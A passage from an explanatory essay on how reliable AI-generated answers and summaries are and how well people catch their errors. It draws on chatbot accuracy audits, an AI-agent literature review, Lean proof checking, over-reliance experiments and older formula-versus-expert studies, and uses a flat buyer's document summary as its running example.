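The broadcasters that graded the answers have a stake in the results, because they compete with AI assistants for an audience and the EBU uses the results to argue for more control over its members' material. Their figures are also dated. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round, which it ran alone, to 37 per cent in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, more than a year after the assistants wrote those answers.

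| Test | Answers or report from | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
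| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, in NPR | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

The definitions explain much of the spread. An answer with "at least one" error may contain many correct statements, and longer answers have more chances to include an error. Suppose a one-page summary of the flat's documents makes 20 statements, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are true is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 per cent. One could describe the same model as wrong in 2 per cent of its statements or in about a third of its summaries.

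None of these tests had people answer the same questions in the same time, so they don't show whether a hurried person would do better, which the track-record argument also needs. In August 2026, NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested six chatbots against four search engines on 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. Every chatbot caught the falsehood in a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots were less likely than the search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Someone who distrusts chatbots and uses a search engine instead may therefore be worse informed, at least about propaganda.

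### Inventions and omissions

A summary can go wrong by including something false or by leaving out something important. Two measures keep these apart:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements in the summary that are correct}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{important points that the summary includes}}{\text{all important points in the documents}}$$

Suppose ten facts in the 400 pages matter to the flat buyer. If the summary makes eight statements, all true, and five of them are among those ten facts, its precision (the share of its statements that are true) is 100 per cent and its recall (the share of the ten facts it includes) is 50 per cent.

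A checker can measure precision with only the summary and the pages it cites, but measuring recall requires a list of everything the summary should have included, compiled without relying on the machine. In the election test, the full reference answers served as that list. Without them, the analysts could hardly have noticed that an answer had left out a step, and incomplete answers were more common than outdated and inaccurate ones combined.

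*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes similar omissions in Britain. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of those questions. None of the chatbots repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. A reader in Cardiff could check such an answer against an official English website and find it correct, even though the rule in Wales is different.

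Citations help with precision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, points out that naming a source makes an answer easier to check. But de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between how the models cited and how accurate they were, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well with very different numbers and kinds of sources. Models also did not reliably send people to the best source. ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, according to the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*.

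### A review that AI agents carried out

Scientific reviews require an enormous amount of reading, and they depend on recall more than most reading does, because a review that misses studies may reach the wrong conclusion even if it describes the others perfectly. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents for nearly all the reading in a review of when people and generative AI do better together than apart, so its findings depend on how well the agents read.

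The work went in stages:

1. The researchers searched two databases and collected the studies behind 12 earlier reviews, which gave them 1,759 records in June 2026.
2. An agent followed citations in both directions. For each paper that passed the full review, it fetched every paper that cited it and every paper it cited. Newly accepted papers became starting points for the next round. By 26 October the process had yielded 15,495 records.
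3. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the title and abstract of each record and kept 2,403.
4. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, looked for a readable copy of each of those papers and kept 420. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and report an experiment that measured how well people did a task both alone and with generative AI.
5. The same model took the numbers out of the 420 papers and produced 1,955 effect sizes.

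If the 2,403 papers averaged 8,000 words, one person reading at 238 words a minute would need about 1,350 hours, or roughly 34 working weeks, to read them. The agents can repeat the exercise whenever new studies appear, which human reviewers seldom do because updating a review takes so much work.

An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If people average 75 points with AI and 70 without, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.5. Many papers print a standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants. With 100 participants, it would be 1 point here. An agent that mistook it for the standard deviation would record an effect size of 5 instead of 0.5, and the averages would still look normal.

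Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work themselves on a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages: screening the abstracts, reviewing the full texts and extracting the numbers. They call this a "sanity check" and give no agreement rate. They also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 repeat a random sample of 30 decisions at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text decisions. In the data extracted from 30 papers, it found no wrong average, standard deviation or number of participants.

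### What the audits can show

The result for extraction is encouraging. A second reader can catch a misread table by checking the same table, and a habit of confusing standard errors with standard deviations would probably have shown up somewhere in 30 papers. Rarer errors could have been missed, because finding no errors in a sample of 30 is still compatible with mistakes in nearly 10 per cent of papers.

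The agreement rates are weaker evidence than they look. The screening agent rejected about 84 per cent of the records, so an auditor that rejected everything without reading it would also have agreed with it about 84 per cent of the time. The real auditor scored 90. The correction for guessing that applied to the detergent experiment works here too. Two readers who each picked 15.5 per cent of the records at random would agree on about 74 per cent of them, so the corrected figure is

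$$\frac{0.90 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.62$$

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent, considering that the disagreements were over borderline papers, but it is a long way from 0.9. At the full-text stage, an auditor that rejected everything would have scored 83 per cent, the same as Claude did. Claude's disagreements there came from papers whose full text it couldn't open, so the figure says little about the reviewing agent's judgment in either direction.

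Missed studies are the biggest gap. The screening agent rejected 13,092 records. If it was wrong about 1 per cent of them, the review would lack about 131 eligible studies, nearly a third as many as it included. A random sample of 30 decisions contains about 25 rejections, and at that error rate there is a 78 per cent chance that all 25 would be correct. A better test would give the agent studies that human reviewers had already found eligible and count how many it kept.

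Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the agents can miss eligible studies, that an early mistake affects everything after it, and that models from different companies may still make similar errors. Similar errors limit how much one model can catch by auditing another. If two models each misread 5 per cent of tables and their mistakes are independent, both will misread 0.25 per cent of tables. If half of the first model's mistakes come from badly laid-out tables that also confuse the second, that figure rises to at least 2.5 per cent, ten times as high.

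AutoAnalysis is in one respect much easier to check than the flat buyer's summary. Its agents keep a table of every candidate paper, including the rejected ones, with the reason for each decision, so someone who suspects that a study is missing can look up why. The buyer could ask for a similar list of every document in the file, with a line on what the model found in it and, if the summary omits it, why. The reasons might be wrong, but the second roof survey would at least be on the list.

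### Trust that rests on outside testing

The buyer has no time to audit anything, but most people who use a medicine or a lift haven't tested it either. They reasonably rely on someone else having done so. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a version of this idea for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. They argued that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without understanding how it produced them, provided the process is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program against known results, checking that small changes in the set-up don't change its answers much, reviewing its past successes and failures, and consulting experts in the field.

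This has an advantage over asking each user to be careful. A user sees one answer and usually doesn't know the right one. Full Fact had worked out the correct answers first and asked the same chatbot every day, so it could see the answers change. Someone who asked only on a good day would have overrated the chatbot, however critically they had thought about its reply.

It then matters who does the testing. Full Fact thinks AI companies "should not be marking their own homework", and cites the head of Microsoft AI as saying that independent auditors can't be people embedded in the companies. Some companies have nevertheless let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.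 OpenAI made agreements with four such organisations in November, and it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Embedded evaluators can examine models and records that outsiders never see, but they lose some independence. They mainly examine whether the models are safe, so the flat buyer would learn more about how well models read leases from a benchmark made of leases.

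Even a good test may not match what the user is doing. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with new rules, lawsuits or a history of controversy, so the error rates they found may be too high for other states. They asked each question once, with no follow-up, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces that may lack the safeguards of the public apps. Results also go out of date. The researchers tested ChatGPT's model in June. By 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT was drawing on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials, so the June results no longer described the product voters were using.

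People can also get worse results from a model than tests of the model alone would suggest. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten scenarios and what kind of care to seek. The models did well when researchers tested them alone, but the people using them did worse, and no better than people who relied on their ordinary resources. The flat buyer may also lose accuracy by asking a vague question or forgetting to upload one of the files, and a score for the model alone wouldn't reflect those mistakes.

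An average can hide rare but very bad answers. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions and answers drawn from the British government's website. It found that both large and small models could do the job, but high variance and "long tails" undermined trust. Suppose one model misstates every repair bill by £100, while another is exactly right on 99 bills and £10,000 out on the hundredth. Their average error is the same, so a housing association with thousands of flats might not mind which it used, but the buyer, who has only one flat, should mind a great deal.

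A published error rate is a good starting point, but users should adjust it for the ways their own case differs. The flat buyer has to adjust it a lot, because tests of answers about news and elections are weak evidence of how accurately a machine will read 400 pages of building records. AutoAnalysis is closer to the buyer's case, since its agents extracted specific facts from long documents, but those documents were scientific papers, which present their results much more clearly than the minutes of an owners' meeting.

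### Many users, one set of errors

Human readers make mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones from each other. Suppose a thousand buyers each read a standard lease clause on their own, with a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding it. About a hundred will get it wrong, and if they compare notes, the other nine hundred can correct them. Now suppose they all use one model that has the same error rate across clauses and always gives the same interpretation of the same clause. An average of a hundred buyers per clause will still be wrong, but only because all thousand are wrong about roughly one clause in ten. Comparing notes won't reveal those errors, because the buyers all have the same answer and will take their agreement as confirmation.

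This matters most when people rely on one another to catch mistakes. A buyer's model may misread the service charge clause, and the buyer's lawyer and the mortgage lender may each check it with the same model. The three approvals would then be worth little more than one, because the readings would be far from independent.

In practice, users share errors only partly, because language models can give different answers to the same question, as Full Fact found, users word their questions differently, and several companies sell competing models. When an error does recur, the company can correct it for every user at once after somebody discovers it, whereas nobody can correct a thousand hurried readers. An outside tester is well placed to discover such errors, but one who uses another language model to grade the answers, as many now do to save time, may share them.

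### Proofs that a computer can check

A simple program can determine whether some outputs are correct. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

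Nobody can read 722 research papers in a day, and few people are qualified to read any one of them. But the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of them, or about 325, came with code for the proof checker Lean. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can follow every step.

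The proof checker Lean starts from a few axioms and rules of inference. It tests whether each line of a proof follows by those rules from the axioms and from what the proof has already established, and it rejects the proof if any line fails. The test is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and it doesn't estimate how convincing the argument is. The part of the program that makes the final decision is small, and specialists have examined it closely, so a reader can trust it without trusting the model that wrote the proof. Once a complete proof passes, the theorem is proved exactly as the code states it.

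People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Lean's natural numbers, for instance, have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A mathematician who forgot this could write a formal statement that looks like the paper's but means something else. A mistake can also give the theorem contradictory assumptions. If they require a number to be above 5 and below 3, no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of anything about it. A sign error within a proof would normally make the check fail, but one in the theorem itself might produce a correct proof of a different theorem.

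Readers should also check what the proof assumes. Lean users can fill a gap with a placeholder or add their own axioms, and Lean can list every such assumption on request. After checking these, a mathematician has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which may take up a page or two when the proof is a hundred pages long. People who know the field still have to judge whether the result is new or interesting.

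A computer can check a quotation or a total for the flat buyer, but it can't check the claim that no large repairs are due, because there are no agreed rules for deriving that claim from six years of minutes. Someone has to read what the owners decided and judge what it will cost.

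## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

No proof checker exists for a summary of a lease, so a mistake in one will stand unless the reader notices it. Researchers can measure how often people notice by making a machine give wrong answers and recording what people do with them. Shaw and Nave (2026) reported three such experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*.

### Following a wrong answer

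The experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. The correct answer is 5 cents.

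Some people answered on their own, while others could open a chat window on each question and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People with the chat window could use it as much as they liked or ignore it.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 14 (the paper's summary gives 15). The averages for people with the chatbot include the nearly half of questions on which they never opened the chat.

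When people did ask the machine, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The gap is a fair measure of how well they noticed errors, because someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would follow both equally often. In the second experiment, some of the 485 people had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

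| Group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People given 30 seconds showed no sign of noticing the machine's errors, although the difference between them and the unhurried group wasn't statistically reliable. Pay and feedback helped a lot, but they were given together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The flat buyer wouldn't get feedback until after the purchase, when the first bill for the roof arrives.

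Time pressure also made an accurate chatbot more valuable. People who had 30 seconds and opened the chat at least twice got 71 per cent right when the chatbot was accurate. People answering alone got 33 per cent right in the same time and 47 per cent with no time limit. When the chatbot was wrong, its hurried users got 12 per cent right.

Shaw and Nave then pooled their data, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they adopted its answer 73 per cent of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 20 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7 per cent of the time.

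Some people were much more likely than others to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers. Each extra standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of adopting a mistake rather than correcting it by 4.4. An extra standard deviation of need for cognition, which is how much someone seeks out and enjoys hard thinking, cut those odds by about half, and a higher score on a two-minute reasoning test cut them by more. But people rated their trust after answering the questions, so relying on the chatbot may have led some of them to report more trust in it.

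Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence rose from 65 to 77 per cent, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The chatbot's mistakes in these experiments were unusually hard to catch, because its wrong answer was always the one people were inclined to give anyway. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents will take the chatbot's 10 cents as confirmation. People would probably have noticed more often if it had answered 70 cents. But language models' mistakes do tend to be plausible, so errors like these can also happen outside the experiments.

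### Whether this is a third kind of thinking

Shaw and Nave explain their results with a theory that adds System 3, artificial cognition, to the intuitive System 1 and the deliberate System 2. System 3 is outside the brain, automated, built from data, and responsive to the person using it. Besides cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender, the theory includes a route called autopilot, in which people adopt the machine's answer without thinking about the question.

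The experiments support a weaker claim. They recorded people's answers and whether they had opened the chat, and counted every mistake people adopted from the chatbot as surrender, even if they had read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. No group got the same answers from a person or a book, so the results don't show that people give in to AI more readily than to other advisers. People who trust a source that has usually been right would behave in much the same way, with or without a third system.

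### Saying "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when a machine offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any of them unanswered. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

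In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask for AI advice. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time the rates were 44 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it.

In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results.

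| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2 without stakes, the share of wrong answers rose from 55 to 89 per cent with the AI, more than the fall in "I don't know" responses can explain. Some people must have given up answers that were right, or right answers they would have reached by themselves. Participants' average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

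Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that financial stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that having AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, but the difference was not significant. Proportionally, stakes multiplied the rate by 1.3 without AI and by 4 with it, so if anything they had a larger effect on people who had AI.

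Even with stakes, people in Study 3 were far too willing to answer. Those without AI were right 27 per cent of the time and wrong 32 per cent, so under the scoring rule they lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI were right 16 per cent of the time and wrong 76 per cent, and lost 6 cents per question. Both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The advice was much worse than most people would get from a good chatbot. In July 2026, the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the question about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy wrong, but they got most of the others right. Someone using one of those models would have had good reason to say "I don't know" less often.

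### Whether it was foolish to defer

The main objection to both sets of experiments is that following a wrong answer can be reasonable. According to the track-record argument, if a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a user who is less accurate and can't check its answers should always follow it. An experimenter who tested the user only on the ten it got wrong would see them follow bad advice every time, and might conclude that they had stopped thinking. Most participants have previously had mostly good answers from chatbots, and nobody tells them that the one in the experiment is rigged.

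Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this more strongly than they suggest. In the first experiment the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet average accuracy was about 51 per cent with it and 46 per cent without it. In the second experiment, accuracy was 52 per cent with the chatbot and 47 per cent without it when there was no time limit, and 39 and 33 per cent when there was one. Only the group with pay and feedback gained nothing, scoring 63 per cent with the chatbot and 64 per cent without it. So even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time did people no harm on average, though in the first experiment it raised their confidence by about twice as much as their accuracy.

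A decent reply is that the participants could easily check the answer by adding the price of the bat to the price of the ball. As with the flat's balcony, a person who can settle a question that easily has better evidence than the machine's track record. The reply is weaker for people who had 30 seconds.

The feedback result doesn't answer the objection either. People who had seen the chatbot fail still followed more than half of its wrong answers, but they had seen it fail only a few times. Suppose someone had previously asked chatbots ten questions and got nine correct answers. After six more answers, three of them wrong, the record would be 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent. People in this group got 64 per cent right on their own, so for someone who couldn't check the answers, following the chatbot would still have been sensible at the end of the experiment.

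Marcoccia and colleagues answer the objection differently. They say that because their AI was nearly always wrong, the fall in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but whether the participants were sensible depends on what they had reason to believe about it. Someone who is 76 per cent confident should answer when a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10, because answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above half. If the participants made a mistake, it was the earlier one of being too sure that a chatbot knew details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

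One result does count against the objection. With money at stake, people in Study 3 asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got more questions right. If they had thought it over and judged the AI to be the better source, money should have made them ask it more often. People seem to have sometimes deferred just because it was easiest.

Neither set of experiments shows how often people would catch a rare mistake. According to the film study, nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right. In the flat buyer's summary, perhaps one statement in twenty is false. A false statement may be harder to notice at that rate than at one in two, since earlier research on automation found that people scrutinise an aid less as they come to trust it.

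### Rejecting an answer that was right

People can also make mistakes by not using a machine that is right. In the first bat-and-ball experiment, people got 29 per cent of the questions wrong when the chatbot would have given them the correct answer. They hadn't opened the chat on about 46 per cent of these questions. If they got a little over half of the questions where they hadn't opened it wrong, as people without the chatbot did, that explains most of the 29 per cent. Not opening the chat is slightly different from under-reliance, which means rejecting an answer one has seen, but it does as much harm.

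Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who did see the answers. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems that other people had built. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before deciding on a final answer. Over several rounds, the players learned which systems to trust. One system, given the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, had answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the system.

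When a team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI teammate had the right one, the team stuck with its own answer 3.9 per cent of the time. When its first answer was right and at least one AI teammate was wrong, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7 per cent of the time. These teams therefore missed correct AI answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, but neither mistake was very common.

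The figures need some caution because the first rate is a share of 998 cases and the second a share of 666, which add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the paper reports. The first rate also understates how much help teams missed, because it leaves out teams that dropped their own wrong answer and picked a wrong AI answer when the other AI answer was right.

About half of the missed help came from cases where one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other AI had the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases, or 64.5 per cent. As in the 10-cent ball example, the team made a mistake, and an AI that shared it made the answer look confirmed. Teams that felt sure of their first answer missed help 17 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for teams that didn't.

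The trivia players followed far fewer wrong answers, 1.7 per cent compared with 80 per cent. They knew their subject, talked decisions over with teammates, answered before they saw the AI's answer, compared two systems and watched both fail in earlier rounds. Any of these could explain the difference, but every team had all of them, so we can't tell from the tournament which mattered.

### Who checks

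A person who can't tell whether an answer is right may still look it up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. One question asked which single man-eating animal was responsible for the most deaths. The chatbot answered a mosquito, but the right answer was a tigress.

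Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 on none, and the other 54 on only some. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. Participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't checking because they had noticed a mistake. The share who never check may be higher in ordinary life, because Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who had both agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes.

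People were a little better at choosing when to check than this suggests, since they went to websites more often on questions they thought too hard for a chatbot. That belief made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but less accurate when it was right, because it also led them to reject correct answers.

Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary websites was not. The website result fits the earlier finding that searching can mislead people. The questions also made it likely, because the researchers had picked topics on which popular web pages disagree and had taken the wrong options from common search results. People chose for themselves whether to use a second AI, so the association doesn't prove that using one helps.

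Half the participants had a friendlier chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with wrong answers more often than the participants who had a neutral chatbot. Across all answers, right and wrong, the difference in agreement was not significant.

### What helps people notice

In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect, five had a negative effect, and six had no explicit effect. The kind of remedy seems to matter a good deal. The table draws mostly on the review by Blanchard and colleagues.

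| Remedy | Effect on people's response to wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Explaining the answer | They followed more wrong answers, and more right ones |
| Listing sources | They followed fewer |
| Leaving inconsistencies visible | They followed fewer |
| Highlighting uncertain parts | They spotted more errors |
| A general warning that AI makes mistakes | Little or none |
| Describing where this system tends to fail | They spotted more errors in three kinds of task |
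| Making people decide before they see the answer | They followed fewer, in an experiment that combined this with similar methods |

Explanations probably backfire because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. In the experiment reported in the first row, people who got explanations also asked fewer follow-up questions.

Explanations may mislead people less when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims that an AI had judged true or false, and asked them whether to use each verdict or do more research. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 39 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 36 per cent for those who saw only the verdict and a percentage. The type of explanation made no significant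 difference.

All three groups could open the AI's two source documents on the same screen. Nearly two thirds of people opened both for every claim, and only three people opened none. In an earlier experiment with links to outside pages, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In the chatbot study with the tigress, only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that people visited came from the chatbot's own links. The flat buyer would therefore benefit from having the model print each passage it relies on next to the claim, instead of giving only a page number.

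Overall, the people in Warren and colleagues' experiment used 73 per cent of right verdicts and 36 per cent of wrong ones. This 37-point gap is wider than in any of the bat-and-ball groups. The documents may be the reason, but there was no group without documents for comparison, and "do more research" was an easy choice because nobody who chose it had to do the research. People also judged documents by poor signs of quality. The experimenters had removed the names of the sources, and some participants thought a document was respectable because it contained statistics.

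Source links can reduce over-reliance even if few people click on them, perhaps because people trust an answer more when they see a well-known name or less when they don't. In the experiments, the researchers chose sources they knew were good. A link to a bad source, or to a good one that doesn't support the claim, might reassure people just as much.

Visible inconsistencies make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. In the trivia tournaments, when both AI systems gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82 per cent of the time. When the systems disagreed and one was right, teams switched only 45 per cent of the time. For the flat buyer, the benefit of seeing inconsistencies still outweighs the added doubt, because they can use a disagreement between two summaries to decide which pages to read.

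Highlighting a machine's less certain output helps people notice errors if that output is more likely to be wrong. In one experiment, people used a language model to choose between cars, and coloured marks on the less certain figures helped them spot wrong ones. Confidence scores helped the trivia teams much less. Teams that used the scores to choose between conflicting answers were right only a little more than half the time, partly because a score of 90 per cent from one system might not be equivalent to 90 per cent from another.

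Warnings are among the easiest remedies to add, and among the weakest. Medical students who saw the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't. In another experiment, a warning that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. Such warnings apply to every answer, so they don't help people identify the wrong ones. A warning that a system often confuses the rules of England and Wales is more useful, but someone has to discover that problem first.

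People who decide before seeing the machine's answer have something to compare it with. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three methods on decisions about food: having people decide first, making them wait for the AI's suggestion, and making them ask for it. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the methods that helped most, and those who enjoyed hard thinking benefited more. The trivia teams also always answered before seeing the AI's answer, but the tournaments can't show how much this helped because no teams saw the AI's answer first.

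Answering first doesn't help a person who has no answer or who would make the same mistake as the machine. The flat buyer, for example, can't estimate the life of a roof. Sources, highlights and explanations relate only to what the machine wrote, so they wouldn't reveal that its summary had left out the roof. But before opening the summary, the buyer can spend two minutes listing what it should mention, such as the roof, the lift, the repair fund and any owners in debt. If the roof is on the list but not in the summary, the buyer has a good chance of noticing.

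## Whether a human check improves on the machine alone

A human check can lower accuracy even though it catches real mistakes, because people who check a machine usually also change some things it got right. A buyer might improve a summary by noticing that it leaves out the roof, then make it worse by crossing out a true statement about the repair fund. Psychologists were measuring this balance decades before language models existed, using formulas simple enough to work out on paper.

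### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each one, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

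When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in a 1954 book, he found about 20 comparisons of experts with a formula, and the formula had done at least as well in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A side counted as clearly better if its lead was at least as large as 60 per cent right against 50. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that the formulas' average advantage was about 10 per cent.

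In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. In 1943, for example, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors had both of those, several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

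Some of the formulas depended on human judgments. In a 1941 study, psychiatrists and a 30-item scale were each used to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Averaged over all the patients, the scale was right about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 per cent. Many of the 30 items were themselves rather vague judgments of the kind psychiatrists made every day, and the scale did better because of how it added them up.

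### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that the professor has broken a leg. Any sensible person would lower the estimate. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it.

In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reported that experts who were free to override a formula in cases they considered exceptions did so too often, and more of their changes were wrong than right.

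Few facts justify overruling a formula as clearly as a broken leg, which is easy to confirm and almost settles the question. A counsellor may notice that a student seems very nervous, but nobody knows how much nervousness lowers grades, and the student's school marks may already reflect it. The observation still feels like special knowledge about this student. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert correctly overrules it in three broken-leg cases. The expert also overrules it in 15 cases that only look unusual, where the formula was right in 12 and wrong in three. The expert has corrected six errors and introduced 12, so the number of correct predictions falls from 80 to 74.

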